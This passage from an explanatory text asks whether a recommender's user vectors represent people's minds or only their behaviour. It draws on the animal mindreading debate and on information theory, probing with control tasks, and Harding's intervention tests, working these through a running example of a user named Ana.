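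Sober describes experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. When an opaque barrier hid one piece of food from the dominant, subordinates tended to go for that piece, but they showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. They were also more likely to take food if they alone had watched someone hide it than if the dominant had watched too. The experimenters concluded that subordinates form beliefs about what the dominant has seen.

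Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reply that a chimpanzee could do all this without any idea of seeing. Chimpanzees probably form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and learn what tends to follow. A subordinate with the category "was present and facing the food" can learn that dominants in that category go after the food. The thought "so he has seen it" would be inferred from the same category and lead to the same prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the chimpanzee has that thought.

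This is the logical problem. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, explains how the philosopher Robert Lurz turned it into a procedure for constructing rival explanations. The procedure starts with an explanation on which one animal attributes a mental state to another. One lists the observable cues from which the first animal could have inferred that state, then removes the state from the explanation and predicts the behaviour directly from the cues. The resulting explanation makes the same predictions as the original.

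The recipe also works on Ana's vector. Someone might propose that the service forecasts her click because its vector represents her interest in outrage. The evidence for that interest is her past clicks, so a sceptic can leave the interest out and explain the forecast by the clicks.

Lurz proposed an experiment that he thought would distinguish mindreading from behaviour-reading. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant takes real yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. It also learns that a transparent red barrier makes yellow things look orange. The experimenter then puts a yellow banana behind the barrier. A subordinate that works out how the banana looks to the dominant should go for it, while one that tracks only the dominant's line of gaze should stay away. Buckner answers that a behaviour-reader could have learned to respond in the same way to a yellow thing behind a red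 barrier and an orange thing in the open. Without considering how things look to the dominant, it would then predict that the dominant will ignore the banana.

Penn and Povinelli (2007) noted that researchers still disagreed about what it would even mean for an animal to have the concept of a mental state. Heyes (2014) adds that many enthusiasts for animal mindreading had since become sceptics.

### Nine links or six

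The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed a criterion that some sceptics accept, and thirst illustrates his argument. Suppose that going without water, eating dry food and eating salt each make a rat drink more, work harder for water and tolerate a bitter taste in it. If each cause leads to each effect separately, the rat needs 3 × 3 = 9 links. If all three causes lead to one inner state, thirst, which produces all three effects, it needs 3 + 3 = 6.

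An intervening variable is a single internal state that links several causes to several effects. Linking each of ten causes directly to each of ten effects takes 100 links, while connecting them all through an intervening variable takes 20. With two causes and two effects, both arrangements take four links, so the variable saves nothing. Applied to mindreading, the idea is that an animal represents a mental state when it groups various causes and effects under one internal code. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, explain that the evidence for such a code is appropriate behaviour in new situations, which the animal achieves by combining information from situations that look quite different.

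Sober makes the argument more exact by counting the probabilities that a model has to estimate from data. For the food experiments, he compares two models. The first has a separate pair of probabilities for each of three kinds of cue, six in all. The second has two, one for when the subordinate believes the dominant saw the food and one for when it believes the dominant did not. The Akaike criterion, a standard statistical score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, minus the number of quantities estimated. Because the first model has four more estimated quantities, it scores higher only if its best-fitting version makes the data more than e^4, or about 55, times as probable as the second model's does.

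That is a real advantage for the simpler model, but the score estimates how well a model will predict new data, not whether the model is true. In *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, Clatterbuck therefore accepts that such scores show the advantages of intervening variables, but finds no way to use the scores to test for one.

A more basic reply, from Povinelli and Vonk, is that both sides already accept intervening variables in the chimpanzee's mind. The two sides disagree about whether these variables represent mental states as well as abstract patterns of behaviour. A variable for "has had the food in its line of gaze" saves exactly as many links as one for "has seen the food". On the version of the debate that *Snipping or Editing?* sets out, the mindreader even needs more beliefs than the behaviour-reader, since both have beliefs about the dominant's behaviour and the mindreader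 has further beliefs about the dominant's mind.

Whiten's count of links is good evidence against a long list of separate habits, but it leaves open what the intervening variable is about. Suppose the service uses 500 past events to forecast responses to 10,000 clips. Linking every event directly to every clip would take 500 × 10,000, or five million, links. Going through the two numbers in Ana's vector takes 2 × 500 + 2 × 10,000, or 21,000. Her vector therefore works very well as an intervening variable, but its two numbers could still be nothing more than tendencies to click two kinds of clip.

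### Blindfolds, buckets and peepholes

Povinelli and Vonk do think one kind of experiment could avoid the problem. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and finds herself in darkness, then puts on a blue one and can still see. Later she can beg from either of two people, one wearing each bucket. She has never watched anyone behave with a bucket on, so if she chooses the person in the blue one, she must be drawing on her own experience of seeing.

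Psychologists used a similar design with 36 infants aged about 18 months. Half first tried an opaque blindfold, and the other half tried a trick blindfold that looked the same but let them see through it. Both groups then watched the same film. A puppet put a toy in the left-hand box, and an actor put on the blindfold. The puppet then took the toy away, and the actor uncovered her eyes. If she could not see through the blindfold, she should look for the toy in the left-hand box.

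Of the 18 infants who knew the blindfold was opaque, 14 looked first towards the window through which she would reach for that box, compared with 6 of the 18 who knew it was transparent. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Both groups watched the same film, so the film can't explain the difference. But the sample was small, and the researchers excluded 12 more infants, mostly because they didn't look at the right places at the right times. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the infants attributed a false belief to the actor or only a failure to see.

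Buckner's objection to the banana experiment also applies here. Someone who learns how a barrier changes the look of things also learns what she can do when it is there. The infants may therefore have expected a person behind thick cloth to miss things, just as they had missed things themselves. But calling this "behaviour-reading" stretches the term considerably, because the infants would be generalising from their own situation to another person's, with no pattern in her behaviour to rely on.

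The results with animals are mixed. *Great apes use self experience to anticipate* (Kano and colleagues, 2019) reports that great apes, too, draw on their own experience in a false-belief test. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer* reports that dogs do not draw on such experience to work out what others can see.

Ravens hide food and guard it from thieves. Bugnyar and colleagues studied this behaviour when the birds could see no competitor's gaze. They taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room, where a person was hiding cheese. Later they gave the birds food to hide, opened a peephole and played recorded raven calls from the next room, which was empty. The nine ravens tested hid food faster, and went back to improve their hiding places less often, than when the windows and peepholes were closed.

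The ravens did not behave significantly differently than in trials where another raven could watch through an open window. But this is weak evidence that they treated the two situations alike, because there were only nine birds and the p-value for the time taken was 0.08. The ravens also failed, as a group, to hide food out of the peephole's view. A determined sceptic could say they were following a rule that food near an open hole gets taken by whoever is on the other side.

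Two experiments on preference come closest to what a recommender does. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, chimpanzees could observe which prey a virtual gorilla and a virtual elephant took and which they left. Neither version of the task gave evidence that the chimpanzees attributed stable preferences to the competitors. *Differing views* reports that chimpanzees predicted a competitor's choice when they could rely on their own preference. They failed when they had no preference and needed to understand the competitor's mistaken perspective, which six-year-old children managed to do.

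Matrix factorisation would easily predict the next choices of the gorilla and the elephant by fitting a vector to each animal's past choices. So we shouldn't treat success at that task as a sign of mindreading, whatever we can learn about chimpanzees from failure at it.

Part of the bucket test's design applies to recommenders, although the test itself does not, since a video service has no experience of watching clips to project onto Ana. Both groups of infants watched the same film, and only the state they attributed to the actor could differ. A test of Ana's vector should likewise keep the click the same and vary what led to it.

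### A dispute about content

Buckner argues that the logical problem has little to do with animals. People recognise cows by their look, their moos and the smell of manure. Someone could dress a horse as a cow, play moos from a hidden loudspeaker and fool everyone. Our idea of a cow therefore follows these signs more reliably than it follows cows, and a sceptic could claim that we represent only the signs. The same holds for anything we detect through evidence. Every theory of content therefore has to explain how a state can be about the thing itself and not just its signs. Buckner complains that the sceptics about animals never say which theory of content they hold.

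Ana's vector comes entirely from a log of clicks, but that alone does not rule out that it represents her mind, since people also learn about each other's minds through behaviour. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* even considers whether "smart behaviour reading" might explain much of how humans understand each other. However, none of this is a reason to think that the vector does represent her mind.

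Buckner's own criterion, which he adapts from Dretske, is based on how a state changes through learning. A state is about something beyond its present evidence if the system can notice when it gets that thing wrong and can draw on new evidence to make the state track it more closely. The system needn't be perfect or able to use every possible clue, as long as its revisions tend to improve that tracking.

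A service that trains only on clicks does poorly by this criterion. When Ana says in a survey that she would rather see documentaries, her vector stays the same, and every later revision makes it a better predictor of her clicks. If the service also learned from surveys, complaints and clips she closed early, and all of these updated the same vector, the revisions might bring it closer to representing what she wants.

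Buckner also thinks an animal's needs matter to what it represents. A dominant's line of gaze matters to a chimpanzee only as a sign of what the dominant sees, which can lead to a beating. But the effort of lifting a stone matters to the chimpanzee in itself, so a sceptic can reasonably say that the animal represents effort and not weight. Clicks are more like effort for a service that earns money from each one, because accurate click forecasts would be useful to it even if they revealed nothing about what anyone wanted.

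### The mislabelled clip

The engineer can use a false belief to construct a case where Ana's click doesn't match her taste. Suppose someone uploads an outrage clip labelled "documentary". The service computes a new clip's vector from its footage, so this one gets (1, 0). Ana reads the label, believes it and clicks.

A model of Ana's behaviour can only attribute her click to the kind of clip she clicked. The forecast was 0.88 and the outcome was 1, so the error was 0.12. A simple training step, with a step size of 1, multiplies the error by the clip's vector and adds the result to Ana's vector, which becomes (2.12, 1). Ten such clicks would raise her first number to about 2.83 and the model's forecast for outrage clips to 0.94, although she wanted a documentary each time.

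A model of her mind also estimates what she took the clip to be. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that she believed the label. She clicks 73% of documentaries and 88% of outrage clips, so the click lowers that probability to 88%. Then she closes the clip after four seconds. If she does so 80% of the time when she expected a documentary, but 10% of the time when she expected outrage, the probability rises to 98%. The model can now treat the click as a click on a documentary, which it had forecast at 0.73. It adds the error of 0.27 to her second number and leaves the first unchanged.

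| | Before the click | Model of her behaviour | Model of her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's vector | (2, 1) | (2.12, 1) | (2, 1.27) |
| Forecast for an honestly labelled outrage clip | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Forecast for an honestly labelled documentary | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Now suppose Ben clicks the same clip after reading the comments, so he knows what it is. The click is the same, but a model of minds should raise his outrage number. It can do this only if the log records some difference, such as that he opened the comments first. Otherwise, neither a system nor a friend who saw only the clicks could tell the two cases apart.

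Lurz's recipe also produces a rival model here, one that represents only behaviour. An engineer could add the label to the clip's vector, and the model would then learn that Ana clicks things labelled "documentary". It would treat her click correctly without estimating her belief. For a single label, it is as good as the model that does estimate her belief.

The engineer can make the test harder for the system by varying how Ana comes to be misled. The cause might be the label, the thumbnail, the channel's name or a message from a friend, and the effects might be a click, an early exit or a complaint. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes 4 × 3 = 12 links, while connecting them through a single estimate of Ana's belief takes 4 + 3 = 7. The engineer can then introduce a new source of error, such as a misleading spoken introduction, and teach the system only that it makes people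 click. If the system immediately forecasts the early exits and complaints as well, it is using something that works across all these cases as a belief would.

A sceptic can still call that state an abstraction over labels and exits. By Buckner's criterion, the state represents Ana's belief if learning keeps linking it to new evidence of what she believes and corrects it when it is wrong about her. Under a stricter theory of content, it might not. Either way, the engineer would correct the label and leave Ana's outrage number at 2.

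## Measuring what the vector carries about the person

An engineer who suspects that user vectors represent people's moods can first check whether the vectors carry any information about mood. If they carry none, they don't represent mood on nearly any theory of representation.

### Information in bits

Fred Dretske gave the strictest version of the informational theory in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He held that a signal carries the information that something is true only if it is certain to be true given the signal. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door only if nothing else would have made it ring. This certainty lets information pass along a chain of signals, as a photocopy of a photocopy still shows the original text. If the links are less than certain, the chain weakens, because two links that each hold 90% of the time may together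 hold only 81%.

Hardly anything in a click log meets this standard, so people who study user vectors need a measure with degrees. Harding uses mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a property in bits. Entropy is found by multiplying each possible value's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign. A mood that is equally likely to be low or good has an entropy of 1 bit, like the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between a property Z and a vector h is

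I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the vector.

As Harding points out, this quantity makes no sense for a single vector. If every user had the vector (2, 1), we would learn nothing about anyone from seeing it.

### The log as a ceiling

Suppose half the service's users are in low spirits this week and half are in good spirits. The log contains one relevant sign, whether the person watched videos at 3 a.m., and it indicates their mood correctly 80% of the time, whichever mood it is. Before looking at the log, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about Ana's mood. Afterwards, one mood has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, which leaves 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The log therefore carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about her mood.

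Ana's vector can carry no more than that. The service computes it from the log, so her mood can affect the vector only by affecting the log. To see why this sets a limit, consider how much the log and the vector together tell us about her mood. That total is what the log carries plus whatever the vector adds to it, which is nothing. It is also what the vector carries plus whatever the log adds to the vector, which can't be negative. So the vector carries at most what the log carries:

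I(mood; vector) ≤ I(mood; log) = 0.28 bits.

This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds for any training objective or network size. The vector can easily carry less information than this limit allows. If the computation gets the sign wrong one time in ten, the vector matches Ana's mood 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time and carries only 0.17 bits.

"The log" must include everything the system takes in, including data about the device and other people's records, so a service with more kinds of data has a higher ceiling. Suppose the log also shows whether Ana skipped comedies and left messages unanswered, and each of these signs also matches her mood 80% of the time. If the three signs are independent given her mood, together they carry 0.59 bits. The independence assumption is generous, since a busy week could produce all three signs in someone cheerful.

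A user vector may be able to carry only a little information about lasting traits. *MusicTwins* (2026), summarising earlier psychological research, describes the links between musical preferences and the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) as generally small, although listening histories can help to predict personality. If two quantities are jointly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to only about 0.03 bits of mutual information.

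We can also measure how much of a user's history the vector keeps. One task in the benchmark *UQABench* (2025) has a language model recover facts from the user's embedding, such as how her history matches a given item, category or brand. A high score shows that the vector has lost little of the history, but not that the history contained anything about the user's mind.

### Running a probe

In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities, so researchers estimate the information with a probe. For mood, the engineer might give 1,000 users a questionnaire and use their answers to label each user's mood as low or good. She trains the probe on the vectors and labels of 800 users, then tests it on the other 200. For each user, the probe outputs a probability of low mood, and its loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label. If the two labels are equally common,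 a probe that outputs 50% for everyone has a loss of 1 bit per user.

Harding explains that a probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the vector. A held-out loss of 0.85 bits therefore suggests that the vectors and the label share at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 bits of mutual information, give or take sampling error. A loss of 1 bit suggests only that this kind of probe found no information about the label.

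If the labels are accurate and the log is the one above, the lowest possible average loss is 0.72 bits. An average loss of 0.5 bits on a large test set means there is a data leak. Perhaps the same people are in both the training and test data, or the log includes their questionnaire answers.

Many studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the property scores higher than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

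The engineer should also train the same kind of probe on the raw counts of what each user watched. If the counts give an AUROC of 0.70 and the vectors 0.60, the network has discarded some of the information or made it harder to read. If the vectors give 0.75, the network has put the information in a form that a simple probe can read more easily, for instance by learning from millions of people which clips attract the same viewers. By the data-processing inequality, a user's vector can't contain information about them that wasn't in their records.

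A high average score can also hide errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose the label is what people would rather be shown, and 900 of the 1,000 users mostly click what they want, while the other 100, like Ana, do not. A probe that detects only what users tend to click will be right about the 900 and wrong about the 100, so the engineer should report the score for those 100 separately.

### Control tasks

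A powerful probe may succeed because of what it learned itself, regardless of what the network learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in probes of language models. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could get the labels right only by memorising words. If a probe does well on this control task, its success on real labels is weak evidence about the network.

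With user vectors, the main risk is that the probe memorises people. Ana may have one vector from her phone and another from her laptop. If the phone vector is in the training data and the laptop vector is in the test data, the probe could recognise her and repeat her label. To check for this, the engineer can give each person a random label, use it for all of that person's vectors, and see whether the probe predicts it. Putting all of a person's vectors on the same side of the split fixes the problem. Random labels should then give an AUROC of about 0.5, and repeating the test with new random labels shows how far the score strays from 0.5 by chance.

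A network's inner states often preserve almost everything in the input, so a sufficiently powerful probe can find almost any property. Harding surveys other safeguards against this. Some researchers restrict the probe to a weighted sum or prefer the smallest probe that does equally well. Others limit its training examples or measure how briefly the labels can be described with the probe's help.

Harding also distinguishes two uses of a probe. It can show where information is easy to read, or it can serve as a proxy for how the rest of the system might read that information. A weighted sum is a good proxy in the video service, because the service only takes a dot product. In a policy network, several layers may come between the hidden state and the choice of clip, and they could use information in ways that a weighted sum would miss.

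### Self-reports as labels

Suppose the mood questionnaire records a person's true mood 85% of the time, and the probe identifies it 80% of the time, the highest accuracy the log allows. If their errors are unrelated, the probe and the questionnaire agree 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71% of the time. Scoring the probe against the questionnaire therefore understates its accuracy by nine percentage points.

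If errors in the questionnaire and the vector are related, the probe can seem to track mood better than it does. Someone who likes to seem cheerful may tick "good" on the questionnaire and also press "like" on cheerful clips, so the probe's predictions match her answers without tracking her mood. Timing is also a problem, because a questionnaire asks about the past week while a vector may summarise a year. A successful probe shows only that the vectors carry information about people's answers. Psychologists need other evidence to establish whether those answers track people's moods.

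Some psychological labels are computed from behaviour rather than reported. *PerFairX* (2025) describes each user of a recommender with five numbers named after the Big Five, but computes them from behaviour such as favourite genres, the spread of the user's ratings and when she is active. Indie and jazz count towards openness, and documentaries and classical music towards conscientiousness. Under this kind of mapping, Ben would tend to score higher on conscientiousness than Ana because he clicks more documentaries, whatever his actual personality. A probe trained on such labels can succeed by reproducing the formula.

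Labels for beliefs can come closer to a mental state. *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024) represents each participant in online debates by the average of the vectors for the beliefs they expressed there. It compares these user vectors with the participants' separate survey answers, including their positions on 48 issues such as abortion and gun control. The vectors separated people with different positions more clearly after the researchers fine-tuned the language model that produced them. But both the vectors and the labels come from what people say they believe, so agreement between them is much easier to achieve than if the vectors came from clicks.

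### Behavioural modes in shopping and film data

Kozaczuk and colleagues, who work at Amazon, made one of the most detailed attempts to find out what user vectors contain, in a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference. They assume that there is a fixed set of "behavioral modes", each a typical pattern of activity such as that of a dog lover or a new parent. Each person mixes a few modes in proportions that add up to 1, and each of her purchases or views comes from one of them. In symbols, the probability that a user produces an observation z is

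p(z) = w₁p₁(z) + w₂p₂(z) + … + w_K p_K(z),

where p₁ is the pattern of the first mode and w₁ is its share of her activity.

If a system makes a user's vector by averaging the vectors of everything she did, the result is approximately a mixture of each mode's average vector, weighted by the share of her activity in that mode. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test for vectors from more complicated networks.

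There may be more modes than there are numbers in a vector. Suppose the video service has three modes, with outrage pointing along (1, 0), documentaries along (0, 1) and rants against documentary makers along (1, −1). Up to scale, Ana's (2, 1) could be two parts outrage and one part documentary, or it could be one part outrage, two parts documentary and one part rant, because (1, 0) + (0, 2) + (1, −1) is also (2, 1). We can't tell which is right from the arithmetic alone, but if most people have only a few modes, the shorter list is a better guess.

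A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, makes this guess for a whole population. It learns a long list of directions and approximates each user's vector as a sum of them with non-negative weights. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the weights, so most weights end up at zero. Kozaczuk and colleagues then showed a language model the histories of users with a high weight on a direction and users with zero weight on it, and asked it to name the direction.

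To check the method against a known answer, the researchers invented 75 modes and 100,000 shoppers with two to six modes each. A language model wrote each shopper's purchase history, with 5–20% of the orders as noise. The researchers trained a transformer on these histories to predict purchases and took a vector of 256 numbers for each shopper. The autoencoder recovered directions for 73 of the 75 modes. Its weights for individual shoppers were less accurate, with an average cosine similarity to the true weights of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. The best possible linear reading of the vectors reached 0.78.

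A standard topic model applied directly to the purchase counts reached only 0.37. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the modes can be harder to find in the counts even if the counts contain as much information as the vectors. The result is good evidence that the method works when people are mixtures of modes, but the researchers had built the modes into the data.

For real data, they used 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers who had also answered a survey. They counted what each person bought in each product category over six-month periods and compressed the counts into vectors of 128 numbers. Someone could then describe an audience, such as coffee enthusiasts, in English. A language model picked the directions whose names fitted the description, and the system ranked people by their weights on those directions. No one trained a probe on the labels,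 so the scores measure what a person could find out by asking in plain language.

They repeated the exercise with a million film ratings from 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, this time with vectors from two kinds of transformer.

| Label | Where the label comes from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pet owner, coffee enthusiast, gardener, board gamer, baby products, musician | Purchases from 2021 onwards, predicted from earlier ones | 0.705 |
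| New parent, moved house | Survey answers about 2021 | 0.715 |
| Audience for a type of film | At least three matching titles in the viewing history | 0.69 |
| Age group, gender, occupation | What MovieLens users stated about themselves | 0.58 to 0.60 |

None of these labels records a mental state. "Coffee enthusiast" means someone who bought coffee products, possibly for an office. A "fan" of Quentin Tarantino is anyone whose history contains three or more matching titles, so a viewer who gave them all one star would still count. The label for becoming a parent records the birth, but not the many ways that parenthood changes what a person wants or feels.

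The life-event score of 0.715 is an average over only two events, both of which leave a trace in shopping data. The survey also asked about other events, including divorce and changes of job, but the researchers left these out because too few people reported them or because they didn't correlate with changes in the categories people bought. If an event leaves no trace in the counts, the data-processing inequality implies that a vector computed from those counts carries no information about it.

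The demographic labels were a control, because no part of the method had seen anyone's age, gender or job. On film audiences, a language model that names directions after film titles might do well simply by matching titles. On the demographic labels, a comparison method that relied on the text of film titles fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The scores of 0.58 and 0.60 are better, but still low.

Some directions in the MovieLens vectors tracked how much people watched rather than what they liked. Such a direction might look like a taste for Hollywood films, because heavy viewers have seen more of them. The researchers compared the users who had the highest weights on each direction to other users who had watched a similar number of films. If the two groups didn't differ in the genres or periods they watched, the researchers relabelled the direction as a "heavy-watcher engagement axis".

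An engineer could apply the same design to the video service's late-night number by comparing people with a high number to others who watch for as many hours at the same times of night. If the first group is no lower in mood, the number adds no information about mood to a record of viewing hours.

### Probing for personality

*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026), the closest recent study to a probe for a psychological property, uses people's writing instead of their clicks. Cho and Cheong learned a vector of 128 numbers for each person, without personality labels, by adjusting it until a language model conditioned on it gave a high probability to that person's own posts. They then trained linear probes to predict the four axes of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.741 for thinking versus feeling, 0.687 for extraversion versus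 introversion, and about 0.65 for both judging versus perceiving and sensing versus intuition.

These results are suggestive but weak. The labels were types that people displayed beside their names on a forum, and such people may well mention their type in their posts. Only 120 held-out people had these labels, so even with an equal split on an axis, an AUROC of 0.65 would be uncertain by about 0.1 either way. With fewer people than numbers in each vector, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly in training, so the results depend entirely on the cross-validation. The paper reports no control task.

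Another of their tests is better controlled. They gave the language model a held-out person's vector, asked it interview questions, and had a classifier trained on human writing judge the personality type from the answers. This gave an AUROC of 0.782, which fell to 0.468 when they used another person's vector, chosen at random. But for people who had taken a Big Five questionnaire, the same procedure gave only 0.588. This may be because the vectors carry more about how people present themselves on a forum than about the traits that questionnaires measure, but the texts also differed, so this isn't certain.

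Even a model trained to measure people's traits and moods does only moderately well. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on psychological scores and other data about people to make these measurements from their writing and their answers to questions. Its measurements correlated with self-reports at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for leading general-purpose models. For jointly normal variables, a correlation of 0.39 corresponds to about 0.12 bits of mutual information. Because the training used psychological scores, we can't infer from this result what a vector trained only on behaviour would contain.

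### Why information is too cheap

Suppose a better study finds that the video service's vectors carry 0.2 bits about mood. That would be useful to know, especially for a privacy officer, but it wouldn't by itself show that the vectors represent mood. The log carries at least as much information about Ana's mood as her vector does, so if carrying information were enough for representation, the log would represent her mood at least as well. So would a backup copy of the log that no part of the service ever reads.

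A vector doesn't need to be trained to carry information about a person either. Suppose Ana has clicked 88 outrage clips and 73 documentaries, and someone uses arbitrary multipliers to replace these counts with 3 × 88 + 73 = 337 and 88 + 2 × 73 = 234. Anyone who has the multipliers can recover the counts, so (337, 234) carries exactly as much information about Ana's mood as the counts do. But nobody would say that choosing the multipliers created a representation of her mood.

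The amount of information also does not settle what the vector represents, since late-night viewing goes with night shifts as well as low spirits. If the vector represented whatever it carried the most information about, it could never represent a mind in preference to a record of behaviour, however well it tracked what the person felt or wanted. Ana's mood reaches the vector only through the log, so by the data-processing inequality the vector always carries at least as much information about the log as about her mood. Under the same rule, a friend's impression of Ana that came entirely from watching her could not represent her mind in preference to her behaviour.

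Harding therefore requires more than information, and next asks whether the system performs worse when only the information about mood is removed from the vector.

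## Changing the vector to test use and error

Harding, in a paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, tests for use by changing a system's inner vector and seeing what happens to its output. She developed the method for language models, but it needs only an encoder that makes a vector, a decoder that uses it, and a task with a measure of success. For the video service, the measure can be the same loss in bits used for probes, calculated from the probability the service gave to what Ana actually did.

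### Ablate, modify and correct

Probes can test Harding's first criterion, that the vectors carry information about a property Z. Testing her other two, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, requires an intervention, which is a function a that turns a vector h into a changed vector a(h).

To test for use, we want to remove the information about Z as the decoder reads it. The difficulty is that nobody knows how it does so. Every multiplication in the decoder is visible, but none of them is labelled "mood". Harding therefore uses probes as proxies for the decoder, and considers every successful probe that could plausibly resemble it. An intervention meets her *ablate* condition if it makes every such probe g_Z less certain:

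H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)),

where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction.

The intervention should also leave everything else as it was. This is the *control* condition, and it requires that for any other property Y, every plausible probe g_Y gives nearly the same prediction as before:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

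An ablate intervention meets both conditions. The system uses the information about Z if such an intervention makes its output worse "in an expected way". Harding explains this phrase with an example from a referee. Given "the man with the children", a language model assigns a probability of 99% to "is" as the next word and 1% to "are". If we remove the information about singular and plural, the model should split its probability evenly between the two. If it switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output might also be worse, but this would not be evidence that it had used the information.

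A *modify* intervention pushes the probes towards a chosen distribution q while meeting the control condition:

D(q ‖ g_Z(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g_Z(h)).

If the system represents Z, it should then behave as though the person had the other property. A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention in which q is the truth. A vector misrepresents Z if correcting it improves the output in an expected way. For instance, suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher thinks this is because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. She can move the vector towards "noun". If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, her explanation passes the test.

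### Ana's first number

Suppose the average user's first number is 1.5, compared with 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. We want to know whether the service uses the information that Ana clicks outrage clips more than most people do. A probe for this computes the logistic function of 4 × (first number − 1.5), which gives Ana a 0.88 probability of having the property and Ben 0.12.

| Change to Ana's vector | Vector | Outrage forecast | Documentary forecast |
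|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Set the first number to 0 | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Set it to the average | (1.5, 1) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Set it to Ben's | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Setting the first number to 0 replaces true information about Ana with false information, so it isn't an ablating intervention, which would only remove the information. Because 0 is far below average, the probe now assigns a probability close to 1 to Ana clicking less than most people, and its entropy falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.03. Ana still clicks the outrage clip 88% of the time, so the service's average loss on that clip rises from 0.53 bits to 1 bit.

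Setting the number to 1.5 does leave the probe at 50%. Ana's loss on the outrage clip then rises only from 0.53 to 0.55 bits, and the same change to Ben's vector raises his from 0.84 to 0.87. The service uses the information, but it affects the loss much less than it seemed to in the first attempt. Most of the earlier increase in loss came from discarding the fact that people in general click this clip often, which real systems usually store in a separate correction for each item.

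Replacing the first number in Ana's vector with Ben's is a *modify* intervention. The service now forecasts her response to outrage clips exactly as it does Ben's, and her documentary forecast doesn't change. An example of a *correct* intervention comes from the month when Ana's brother borrowed her account and her vector became (3, 1). When she returns, the service forecasts a 95% chance that she will click an outrage clip. Setting the first number back to 2 lowers the loss from 0.59 bits to 0.53, so by Harding's test the vector misrepresented how often Ana clicks outrage clips.

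Suppose we call the property "enjoys outrage clips" instead. For most users, clicking and enjoying go together, so a probe for enjoyment might well rely on the same number. The ablate and modify interventions would have the same effects as before, so they would support both descriptions equally. The control condition would separate the two only if we could change the information about enjoyment while keeping the click tendencies fixed. We can't, because Ana's two numbers determine her click probabilities for both clips, and any change to her vector changes at least one of those probabilities. Harding accepts that when two properties can't be separated in this way, it may be indeterminate which of them the vector represents.

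If we ignore the control condition and "correct" the vector to match Ana's survey answer, her numbers swap to (1, 2), which puts the documentary first. Her clicking habits haven't changed, so the average loss over the two clips rises from 0.68 to 0.79 bits. Measured by clicks, the original vector was not mistaken. If we measured the service by whether Ana was glad to see the clip at the top of her feed, the same swap would be an improvement. Whether the swap corrects an error depends on the task, which Harding deliberately stipulates instead of deriving from facts about the system.

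### Approximating the ideal

Harding presents her conditions as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. Nobody can train every plausible probe, so she suggests training several and treating them as a sample. If the sample misses the way the decoder reads the property, an experimenter may remove the wrong thing, see no effect and wrongly conclude that the system doesn't use the information.

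It is also impossible to control for every other property. Harding recommends controlling for many, since probes take little compute, and comparing the intervention with a random change of the same size. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) made this kind of comparison in BERT. Erasing the direction for negation reduced the distance between matched pairs of sentences by about 10% in a late layer, compared with 0.1% for random erasure. The study also checked whether the effects were specific to the erased concept, and 8 of 11 checks passed. One failed because BERT scored 96.3% on the task before erasure, which left too little room to detect a drop. An engineer could easily have the same problem with a clip that nearly everyone clicks.

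The test can also mislead when many layers come between the vector and the output. Later layers may compensate for the change and hide its effect, or the change may push the vector outside its usual range and cause strange behaviour unrelated to the property. These problems matter for a policy network but hardly at all for a single dot product.

One might try to avoid these problems by replacing Ana's vector with that of someone who differs from her in only one respect. Harding points out that this assumes the other vector correctly represents its own input. It would also be hard in practice to find a person who resembles Ana in everything except her taste for outrage.

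### Properties that share directions

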